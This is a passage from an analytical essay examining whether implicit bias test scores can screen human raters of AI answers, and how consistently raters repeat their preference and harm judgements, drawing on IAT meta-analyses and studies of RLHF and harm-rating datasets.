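The main evidence comes from an experiment on 18 university campuses, in which students took a race IAT twice, a few days apart at most. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021), a later reply to critics, reports that individual students' scores correlated at only 0.25 between the two tests, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. The 0.25 probably understates how stable IAT scores are in general. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024), who reanalysed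 the experiment, report that the students took a shortened version with 64 scored trials, about half the usual number. Many students had also just been through an exercise designed to lower their scores, and its effect had worn off by the second test.

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, objected that these findings don't require bias to be a feature of situations. If each person has a stable level of bias that the IAT measures badly, and people in some places are slightly more biased than people in others, averaging the scores in each place will cancel the errors and reveal the difference.

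The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to people instead of sittings, shows how small that difference can be. If location accounts for only 2% of the variance in individual scores, the average of 100 people from one place will correlate at about 0.67 with the average of another 100 from the same place. A strong correlation between group averages therefore doesn't show that location matters much to any individual's score.

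Connor and Evers illustrated this point with days of the week. On Project Implicit's website, average scores are slightly higher on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the weekday averages correlate at 0.95 across datasets. Yet the weekday explains only about 0.01% of the variance in individual scores, while a person's own previous score explains about 6%. They thought it would be strange to conclude that implicit bias is mainly a feature of weekdays.

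Payne and colleagues replied that they had never denied the role of measurement error and that their critics had merely restated the model. They conceded that one sentence in their original article was ambiguous. They had meant that the variation between situations is more reliable than the variation between individuals, not that situations account for more of the variation in scores. They also argued that averaging alone doesn't create stability. When they shuffled the students at random into 18 imaginary campuses, the correlation between campus averages fell to about the level for individual students, so the real campuses must have differed in some lasting way.

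The cause could still be either the campus or the kind of student who goes there. Connor and Evers removed the highest scorers from high-scoring campuses and the lowest scorers from low-scoring ones, and found that the campus averages became less stable. They took this as a sign that the stability came from individuals. Payne and colleagues answered that a student who walks past a Confederate monument every day might have a consistently high score because of the monument, so removing that student would also remove part of the campus's effect.

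Both readings fit the data, because the same students stayed on the same campuses throughout. Other experiments have found lower anti-Black bias on implicit tests when people see Black Americans at a church or a family barbecue than when they see them in a prison, so the immediate situation clearly has some effect. But Greenwald and Lai cite a study of 95 topics, with over 100,000 participants, in which people's IAT scores were more closely related to their own stated attitudes than to what they thought most people in their culture believed. That is hard to explain if the test only measures the attitudes common around them.

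A company could run a better test than either side has, because it can assign raters to different working conditions. It could have the same raters work for a week under each of two sets of conditions, in random order, and check whether each rater's bias score stays about the same or changes with the conditions.

### Which part of the score is stable

An IAT score mixes several things, some of which may be more stable than others. Elder and colleagues tried to separate them in six datasets covering 2,036 people who had taken the race IAT twice, from a few minutes to two years apart.

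They used a statistical model based on right and wrong answers, not response times. Suppose a White face appears when "White" and "bad" share a key. A participant who associates White people with good things may feel drawn to the wrong key. The model estimates how likely that association is to be triggered, how likely the participant is to work out the correct answer, and how likely they are to override the association when the two conflict. If neither the association nor the correct answer comes to mind, the participant guesses. Different combinations of these probabilities produce different patterns of mistakes, so the model can estimate the probabilities from the mistakes.

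People were more consistent in how well they did the sorting task than in the bias it was meant to measure. The ability to work out the correct answer was the most stable part, with a consistency between occasions of 0.52 on a scale similar to a correlation. The figure was 0.32 for the association between White and good, and 0.10 for the one between Black and bad. A second model, which divides up the process differently, gave similar results, with 0.44 to 0.49 for accuracy and 0.23 for the associations.

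Elder and colleagues tested whether the associations had really changed or the model had measured them badly by simulating answers from known values and checking how well the model recovered them. Overall, recovery of the associations fell short of the standard they had set in advance, so they couldn't rule out poor measurement. Recovery was much better in the largest dataset, 1,240 visitors to Project Implicit's website, but the associations there were still very inconsistent (0.10 to 0.14). Elder and colleagues took this as support for the view that associations depend on context.

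The problem with that reading is that these visitors took both tests in a single browser session, so most of them were presumably in the same place throughout. If context explains the change, it can't be the kind that a campus or a county provides. These visitors were also unusual in choosing to retake the test straight away, and some may have been trying to get a result they liked better. Across the six datasets, longer intervals between tests didn't clearly make the associations less consistent, although six datasets are too few to say much about that.

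The model's figures are a reason not to treat a rater's stable D score as proof of a stable bias. They don't apply directly to the D score, though, because D depends mainly on speed and most people make few mistakes.

### One rater and a pool of raters

A company can therefore learn very little about a particular rater from a single IAT. A score of 0.35 is weak evidence that the rater leaned one way on the day of the test, and weaker evidence that they will lean that way next month. Rejecting raters on that basis would be unfair and would accomplish little, since more than half of those rejected would have passed on a second try. Four sittings on different days would give a usable ranking, at least for raters who stay long enough and answer honestly. The first premise of the sceptical argument is a serious obstacle to screening raters with one test, but it doesn't prove that a stable score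 is impossible to obtain.

The same test can describe a pool of raters precisely. If 200 raters take it once and average 0.35, the 95% interval for the average is about 0.29 to 0.41. A company comparing two vendors, each with 200 raters, could detect a difference of about 0.08, a tenth of the difference needed to tell two individual raters apart. Neither side in the bias-of-crowds debate would dispute this, since both accept that averaging removes random error.

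Systematic error would remain, as Payne and colleagues also note. If the test's disputed neutral point isn't zero, every pool's average will be off by the same amount. The company could still compare vendors, but it might be wrong to call a pool "moderately biased." A pool's average also doesn't show which raters to retrain or whose labels to weight less. It could give the company a reason to check that vendor's labels for bias, if IAT scores are related to how people label.

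## Whether an implicit bias score predicts what a rater will do

Even a perfectly stable score is useless for screening raters if it doesn't predict how they label answers. This is the second premise of the sceptical argument, and sceptics doubt that IAT scores predict any behaviour well. Most of the evidence is about behaviour other than labelling, such as how close people sit to a Black stranger, whom they hire or which group they give money to. Researchers summarise it with the correlation r, which is 0 if scores and behaviour are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that is associated with the score, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

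### Why the average fell from 0.27 to 0.10

The first large review, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009), pooled 122 research reports with 14,900 participants and found an encouraging average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour. Questionnaires predicted behaviour better overall, at 0.361, but the IAT did better in the 32 samples that looked at behaviour between Black and White people. That fits the idea that people hide their opinions on sensitive topics.

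Four years later, Oswald, Mitchell and three colleagues reviewed only studies of race and ethnicity and found an average correlation of 0.14. They also concluded that the IAT predicted nothing that a questionnaire didn't. Fuller (2021), in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, traces the disagreement partly to which behaviours each team counted. Greenwald's team included a behaviour only if the original researchers had predicted that it would correlate with the IAT, while Oswald's team included the others too. Greenwald and two co-authors later compared the two reviews' averages, which they gave as 0.22 and 0.14, and attributed a little over half of the difference to this rule. The two teams also used different statistics to combine several results from the same study.

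Counting every result unfairly lowers the average, because some researchers measure a behaviour precisely because they expect it to be unrelated to the IAT. But if only predicted results count, researchers can decide what they "predicted" after seeing the data, which raises the average. Fuller considers the two rules equally defensible.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues including Greenwald and Banaji, is the largest review. It pooled 217 reports with 36,071 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.10 between test scores and behavior. Results varied so much that Kurdi and colleagues expected the true correlation in a new study to fall anywhere between −0.14 and 0.32. The median sample had 40 people, far too few to detect a correlation of 0.10, and they wrote that many of the studies "should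 never have been undertaken".

The defence of the IAT rests largely on the results the reviewers found when they narrowed the set of studies. In the 13 studies that met five conditions, the average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was 0.37. These studies set out mainly to test that link, used a standard IAT or one close variant, sorted words that were true opposites, compared how people treated two groups instead of one, and measured a behaviour that closely matched the attitude. As the reviewers relaxed these conditions, the average fell to 0.23, then 0.13, then 0.10.

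The figure of 0.37 is probably too high. The reviewers chose conditions that were already associated with larger correlations in the same data. They also admitted that some researchers may have made the link between implicit bias and behaviour their main topic only after finding one. The evidence that a close match matters is also shaky, because matching no longer had a significant effect when a coder who hadn't seen the results judged how well each pair matched.

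Still, the average correlation in the review was higher for direct comparisons of two groups (0.15) than for ratings of a stigmatised group alone (0.09). This is encouraging for research on preference labels, because a label that records a choice between answers in two dialects is a direct comparison.

The best choice of test is less clear. Kurdi and colleagues found that the standard IAT predicted behaviour better than its variants. But *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) analysed data from more than 100,000 people and found that the single-category IAT, a variant with only one social group, predicted best.

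Modest correlations are normal in psychology. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, point out that SAT scores correlate at 0.24 with first-year college grades, and that people's beliefs about other groups correlate at 0.12 with their behaviour. They explain that behaviour depends on much more than one attitude. Someone who loves hot dogs may still not want one at 7:30 in the morning, or may be on a diet. This is a good answer to critics who treat the IAT as unusually bad, but it doesn't help a company that has to make decisions about individual raters.

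Brownstein and colleagues also argue that implicit measures should predict best when people act spontaneously. An earlier review of priming tests supports this, with a correlation of about 0.40 where theory predicted a link and almost zero where it didn't. Kurdi and colleagues found no such pattern for the IAT, but they did find that questionnaires predicted deliberate behaviour better than spontaneous behaviour. Rating AI answers is fairly deliberate.

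### An experiment by people who disagreed

The best single study is *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 2,114 White Americans. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run an experiment together. The team included Mitchell and Tetlock, who had worked on Oswald's sceptical review, and Hahn, who had shown that people can predict their own IAT results.

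The participants took four implicit tests, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination, one of which involved trusting a partner with money. The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates what several measures have in common and treats the rest as noise or as specific to one measure. The model produced an implicit factor, a self-report factor and a discrimination factor. The researchers then estimated how well the first two predicted the third, and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them.

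Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the implicit factor explained about another 2.5%. Kurdi and colleagues had found a much smaller gap, with standardised effects of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. The newer result deserves more weight because most of the older studies hadn't reported how reliable their measures were, and Kurdi's team had to simulate the missing values.

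Both percentages come from a model that removes most of the noise, so they don't describe what a company would get from the raw scores of one test per rater. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, lists the raw correlations between the race IAT and the four tasks: 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. They average about 0.08, so a single IAT typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in a task. Self-report would also predict a single task much less well than the model's 45%, because the tasks were not very reliable.

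Implicit measures predicted behavior somewhat better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to control impulses and keep track of a task) and among those less motivated to control prejudice. They might also predict better for raters at the end of a long shift, but the study compared different people and didn't test the same people when tired.

Axt and colleagues say that their results can be interpreted optimistically or pessimistically. An optimist can find them "encouraging for the predictive validity and utility of indirect measures", because those measures reliably correlated with discrimination and added some predictive power to self-report. A pessimist can reply that 2.5% is very little for four tests and a sample of more than 2,000. The collaborators agreed that the next step is to study whether implicit attitudes matter in organisations that hold people accountable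 for their decisions.

### One attitude or two

Two critics responded to an early version of the paper in December 2025, and both doubted that even the 2.5% reflected a separate implicit attitude. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, first simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended on a single attitude. Each person took two imperfect tests of that attitude, one explicit and one implicit. The tests were related to behaviour only through the attitude, yet both significantly predicted behaviour, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.10. This happens because each test has its own noise, so a second test improves the estimate of the attitude.

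Feraco then reanalysed the real data, adding a general racial attitude that influenced both the implicit and the self-report factors. The general attitude predicted discrimination with a coefficient of about 0.15, and the part of self-report separate from it had a coefficient of about 0.60. The separate implicit part had a coefficient of 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant. Feraco concluded that the unique contribution of implicit measures disappears in a correct model.

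Feraco's model, as printed, can't establish that. Once the 12 measures are reduced to three factors, the data provide six numbers about those factors (three variances and three covariances), but the model has eight unknowns to estimate from them. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit equally well, including the original result, in which the general attitude has no effect of its own. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't be enough to distinguish between the solutions.

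The simulation still shows that a unique 2.5% doesn't prove that implicit attitudes are a separate cause of discrimination. But this doesn't matter to a company that only wants to predict labels, because a second noisy test improves prediction whether it measures a second attitude or the same one again. With the values Feraco built into the simulation, adding the implicit test should raise the explained variation from about 3.8% to 4.6%. If there is only one attitude, though, a longer questionnaire could improve prediction as much and would be easier to give.

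In Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, Schimmack objects that the implicit factor may partly reflect skill or habits at one kind of task. Two of the four implicit tests, evaluative priming and a test in which people judge a neutral symbol after seeing a face, contributed little to that factor, so it came mainly from the standard IAT and the single-category IAT, which use nearly the same procedure. Schimmack compares this to two thermometers left in the sun, which will agree with each other better than with one in the shade without being more accurate.

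The estimated correlation between the implicit and self-report factors was 0.41 in the published model, which assumed that the two IATs had nothing in common beyond the implicit attitude. The correlation rose to 0.74 when Schimmack instead assumed that the IAT and the symbol test were equally valid. A model with a single attitude behind all 12 measures also fitted very well after he allowed extra correlations between three pairs of similar measures.

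These results weaken the case for two distinct attitudes but don't settle the question. Schimmack chose the extra correlations after seeing where the simpler model failed, so the single-attitude model needs a test on new data. His estimate of 0.74 has a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.92, which is consistent with some difference between the two factors.

Axt and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to either critic. Comments under Schimmack's second post contain responses in the names of Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji, but each is introduced as AI-written, so they aren't evidence of what those researchers think.

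### Whether small effects add up

Defenders of the IAT often argue that implicit bias can do great harm over many decisions even if its correlation with behavior is weak. Kurdi and colleagues give the example of 5.7 million job openings, each with an equally qualified man and woman applying. They calculate that if the correlation between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions were 0.10, men would get 3.36 million of the jobs and women would get 2.34 million.

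A correlation between bias scores and decisions describes how more biased employers differ from less biased ones, but the calculation treats it as showing whether employers favor men or women on average. Suppose the more biased half of employers choose the man 55% of the time and the less biased half choose him 45% of the time. The correlation is 0.10, but men and women get the same number of jobs. If every employer instead has the same bias and chooses the man 60% of the time, men get 60% of the jobs, although the correlation is zero.

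Oswald and colleagues objected that claims that implicit bias has large real-world consequences rest on "arguably … untenable assumptions". Fuller disagrees and thinks the effects plausibly matter for both individuals and groups, but accepts that the correlations don't prove that implicit bias causes discrimination.

The argument's basic idea is still right, and it applies particularly well to AI training, where a small bias shared by many raters doesn't average out. But a company has to measure the size of that bias from the labels, not from the correlation between raters' IAT scores and their choices. A correlation near zero wouldn't show that the labels were fair.

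### What screening would achieve

If a company gives every rater an IAT and drops the 20% with the highest scores, the average score falls by 0.35 standard deviations, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Because the scores predict bias in labelling imperfectly, with correlation r, the average bias in labelling falls by only 0.35 × r standard deviations.

In the earlier example, a 0.2-point lean towards a prestigious dialect makes it win about 55% of comparisons between equally good answers. For illustration, suppose this lean has a standard deviation of 0.2 across raters. The last column shows how many of the 20 most biased raters in a pool of 100 the company would reject.

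| Correlation between score and lean | Fall in average lean (standard deviations) | Wins for the favoured dialect | Most biased raters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.035 | 54.8% | 5 of 20 |
| 0.274 | 0.10 | 54.5% | 6 of 20 |
| 0.37 | 0.13 | 54.3% | 7 of 20 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 53.2% | 20 of 20 |

At a correlation of 0.10, rejecting raters by their test scores removes only one more of the most biased raters than rejecting the same number at random. Fifteen of the people rejected are not among the most biased. Averaging scores from four sittings would raise the correlation only to about 0.13.

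Even with a perfect test for removing the most biased raters, the favoured dialect would still win 53.2% of the time (bottom row), because the whole pool shares most of the bias in this example. Removing raters works well only when a few of them cause most of the bias.

Kurdi and colleagues, who include two of the IAT's leading advocates, write that they have always advised against using a single IAT to select people, for example in hiring. The figures in the table support that advice, even with their most favourable correlation.

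Bias scores might work better for comparing pools of raters than for comparing individuals. Kurdi and colleagues cite research in which regional averages tracked regional outcomes more closely than individual scores track individual behaviour. For example, US regions with higher average race bias on the IAT had more police use of lethal force against African Americans. But regions differ in many other ways, and any of those differences could explain both the scores and the outcomes. The same problem would arise when comparing two vendors whose raters differ in age, politics and country.

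### Raters' attitudes and their labels

No published study appears to have given raters an IAT and compared the scores with their preference labels for AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from people labelling hate speech. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues recruited 1,228 Americans to judge 56 social media posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and immigrants. Each participant also took an IAT about one of the groups.

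People with more implicit bias against a group labelled more of the posts about that group as hate speech. The paper gives the increase as 0.1% for each point on the IAT, but this looks like a mistake, since the reported coefficient of 0.09 corresponds to about 9%. A full point is a large difference on the IAT. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, as assumed earlier, a typical difference between two people would change the number of hate labels by only about 4%.

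People with higher IAT scores flagged slightly more hate speech, which is odd because one might expect people biased against Muslims to be less likely to call an anti-Muslim post hateful. The same study's questionnaire results gave some support to that expectation, since participants gave more hate labels when they considered the group competent. A company that rejected high scorers on the IAT would have lost the raters who flagged slightly more, but it's hard to say whether that would have made the labels better or worse, because the researchers deliberately picked posts on which expert raters had disagreed.

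Questionnaires can predict labels much better than an IAT. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). If a company dropped the 20% of raters who scored highest on that scale, the pool's average leniency towards such posts would fall by about 0.20 standard deviations. That is nearly six times the fall from dropping the same share of raters by their scores on an IAT with a correlation of 0.10.

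Those ratings were easy to predict from the questionnaire, though. It covered the denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", so agreeing with the scale and excusing the post are almost the same opinion. Harmless posts in African American English are closer to the case of a rater who marks down a dialect. For those posts, the scale's correlation with ratings of racism was only 0.09, and its correlation with ratings of offensiveness was not significant.

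In a second study, 173 people rated posts from a pool of 571, with six people rating each post, which is closer to how companies collect labels. The links between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were weaker, at −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism, although these figures come from a different kind of analysis and a one-question version of the scale. Conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did.

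A smaller study also suggests that raters' politics are related to how they label. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 crowd workers label misogynistic tweets and compared the results with experts' labels. Left-leaning workers matched the experts 70% of the time, right-leaning ones 63% and centrists 58%. Left-leaning workers may have been better at recognising misogyny, or their idea of it may have been closer to the experts'.

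All of these people were research participants with little reason to lie. Job applicants would have a reason to, so the questionnaire's advantage over the IAT would probably shrink in hiring. Making the questionnaire anonymous would remove that reason, but the company then couldn't tell which raters to reject.

These problems led Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, to propose measuring bias within the rating task itself. A worker would judge an item and later judge a near-copy that changed the person's race or gender and otherwise differed only in unimportant details. The bias score would be the average absolute difference between the paired judgements. They had not yet tested the method, and a clear weakness is that a worker who answers erratically would also get a high score, even without favouring either group.

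## How consistently raters judge the same answer twice

A rater's labels must be somewhat stable before anyone can predict or correct them. If a rater would have picked the other answer an hour later, no attitude test could have predicted the choice, and it isn't clear what a correction should aim for. Companies could check for stability by showing raters some of the same answers twice, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used preference datasets rarely contain such repeats.

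### Answers without opinions

Survey respondents can be inconsistent too. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists call such an answer a non-attitude. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. Raters often have no such option, and Anthropic's crowdworkers couldn't even record a tie.

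A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot, from whichever considerations come to mind. People may choose A over B, yet give B the higher score when rating each separately. They also react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A rater might find a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity fair one day and evasive the next, and both views are reasonable.

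Constructed preferences can still have value as training data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a real but weak preference, and the Bradley-Terry model is designed for such cases. It gives two nearly equal answers nearly equal chances of being chosen, so raters should often switch between them. Switching is a problem when something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, sways the choice. A rater with no opinion still has to choose and may well go by length or dialect, so non-attitudes can add bias as well as noise.

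### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets. The first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains ratings from 1,500 people who chatted with 21 language models and rated the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Ghafouri's team found 683 pairs of near-identical prompts where the same person had rated both answers. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

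The team then narrowed these down to 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and sorted them by likely cause. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes. For example, one person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In four cases the rater seemed confused or inattentive, for example giving 47 to an answer that only repeated the question. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

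These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are. The team chose the 44 pairs because the scores differed, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes is a share of conspicuous disagreements, not of all labels. The 19.9% may also overstate inconsistency, because the two answers weren't identical in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and raters may have been right to score them differently.

The repeated ratings were also close together in time, since the whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average. After the opening turn, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and these can easily be identical when the prompt is only "thank you". A participant might have pushed one slider up just to pick a winner. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the participant left the slider in the middle.

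The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The 56% figure probably comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs described in an appendix. Most of these may be different models' answers to the same prompt rather than repeats. Participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation, or at most about 48,000 across the dataset's 8,011 conversations. The study showed them these answers to learn which they preferred, so rating them differently would not be inconsistent.

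### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (most harmful). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

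However, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful in four of the seven pairs. For example, one prompt in a pair about a school's student records asked for more personal details than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater agreed with the researchers and scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two wordings equivalent.

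| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Raters were consistent about the obviously harmless request. For the app request, more than a fifth of them changed their score a lot the second time, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average hardly changed. For the reactor request, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters wouldn't fix that.

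One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that judgement is debatable for the reactor pair. The first wording was a question about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", which sounds more like sabotage than the second, a plan to "maximize reactor power output". With only three pairs, one doubtful judgement matters a lot.

### Are consistent raters harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts.

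The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri's team concluded that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, so their inconsistency isn't neutral noise.

That conclusion depends on whether the ratio measures inconsistency, which is doubtful. Li's team deliberately included prompts of varying severity. A careful rater who judged each prompt only by how dangerous it is, regardless of topic, would have a ratio near 1 and count as highly inconsistent.

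The scale's upper limit could also produce some of the correlation. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts about child harm at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five about privacy at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A harsher rater sees the same differences but would score everything 30 points higher. The privacy scores become 30 to 70, but the child harm scores can't exceed 100, so they become 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The limit reduces the harsher rater's ratio for child harm to 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the lenient rater.

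Dividing by the rater's own spread corrects for part of this. The harsher rater's scores are less spread out overall, which raises the privacy ratio from 0.20 to 0.33, so the average of the two ratios falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. The ceiling could therefore explain much of the correlation if most themes were near the top of the scale, but little if they were spread evenly. The ratings are public, so anyone could check this by leaving out the prompts that most people scored very high.

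Careless raters may also explain part of a 13-point gap, but not most of it if the 14 prompts in the seven pairs are typical. Someone who moves the slider at random averages about 50 and will look permissive next to attentive raters who average 70. Those 14 prompts averaged about 55, which is too close to 50 for random ratings to make that much difference.

The paper's most quoted result, that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, seems to be an error. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) differed from those of the full pool. When they drew only from the less consistent half, 11 differed. The reported figure is close to the two counts combined, 28 of 150 (18.7%).

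Even 11.3% is probably high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues designed the dataset so that about 64% of the prompts would be near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change a verdict. Some verdicts would also change if only a random half of the raters were counted, and the simulation didn't include that comparison. Ghafouri's team didn't retrain a model either, so their work doesn't show whether filtering would improve one.

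They also tried to predict the ratio from 14 characteristics of 97 raters, including age, education, politics and psychological traits, and none had a clear effect. If this holds for real repeats too, a company can't identify inconsistent raters from an application form and has to have them rate something twice.

### Asking again days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test much closer to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

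Agreement of 68% sounds close to the 50% expected from coin flips, but it is compatible with fairly clear preferences. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is:

Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For 68% agreement, p is 0.80. By the same calculation, p is about 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. The calculation treats all pairs in a group as equally difficult and ignores ties. With only ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers still decided to keep only the strong preferences for their main analysis.

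Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study in which participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 decisions per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. Participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. At 20%, p is again 0.80, so the hardest kidney decisions were about as unstable as the comparisons of AI answers.

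These participants were probably more consistent than most, because the analysis included only the 404 of 1,410 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Even so, models trained on people's choices made 5–16% more errors when predicting the choices of unstable participants than those of stable ones.

Keswani and colleagues don't treat all of this instability as noise. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without an obvious pattern. A person who has thought harder about kidney allocation may have good reasons to answer differently in the fifth session. The choices alone don't show whether that person has learned something or is tired, so it's unclear which answer an AI system should be trained on.

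A much smaller study also suggests that changes can follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but chose different labels. The sequence of labels was similar both times, but shifted by one step. The study covers only one reader and three texts, but a simple agreement rate would have missed this pattern.

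For routine use, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is rather few. If a rater agrees with themselves on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 90%, which is too wide to distinguish a very good rater from one who is guessing. With 100 repeats and the same rate of agreement, the interval would be about 61% to 79%.

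### Consistent and still biased

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes three kinds of agreement distinguished by Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in analysing texts. Stability is a rater's agreement with their own earlier judgements, reproducibility is agreement with other raters, and accuracy is agreement with a standard. Having a rater judge the same items again measures only stability. A rater who marks down a regional dialect every time is perfectly stable, and so is one who always takes "helpful" to mean something the company didn't intend.

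Removing inconsistent raters can increase the bias in the labels. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, half the raters choose the one in the prestigious dialect 60% of the time, and the other half choose at random. Together they choose that dialect 55% of the time. Without the random raters, the figure rises to 60%. The labels will also reflect real differences in quality more strongly, so the reward model may still improve, but it won't be any fairer.

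Inconsistent labels do make it harder to find out which raters are biased. Psychologists describe this with the attenuation formula:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose raters' lasting attitudes to a dialect correlate at 0.40 with their lasting tendency to mark it down. If researchers measure the attitude with a single IAT and the tendency with a handful of labels, and both measures have a reliability of 0.50, they should expect to observe a correlation of 0.40 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.20. The IAT would appear to explain 4% of the differences between raters, although the underlying attitude explains 16%.

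Such noise could explain some of the weak correlations between IAT scores and behaviour, but a company that screens raters still has to use the noisy score. If each rater made enough comparisons to raise the reliability of the labels to 0.90, the expected correlation would rise slightly, to 0.27. Averaging each rater's scores from four IATs as well, which gives the IAT score a reliability of 0.80, would raise it to 0.34.

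The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a rater takes the IAT and labels the answers during the same bad week, their mood may affect both.

### Strain that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed in 2026 that this kind of temporary state could bias an entire dataset. Their rater-state hypothesis is that people who work under prolonged stress, or who see a lot of distressing material, start to prefer different answers. The strain could come from the comparisons themselves, if these involve abuse or suicide, or from other work, since the same vendors may also assign people to label violent content. The proposed effect on the labels is:

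Average preference = p₀ + f × δ(x)

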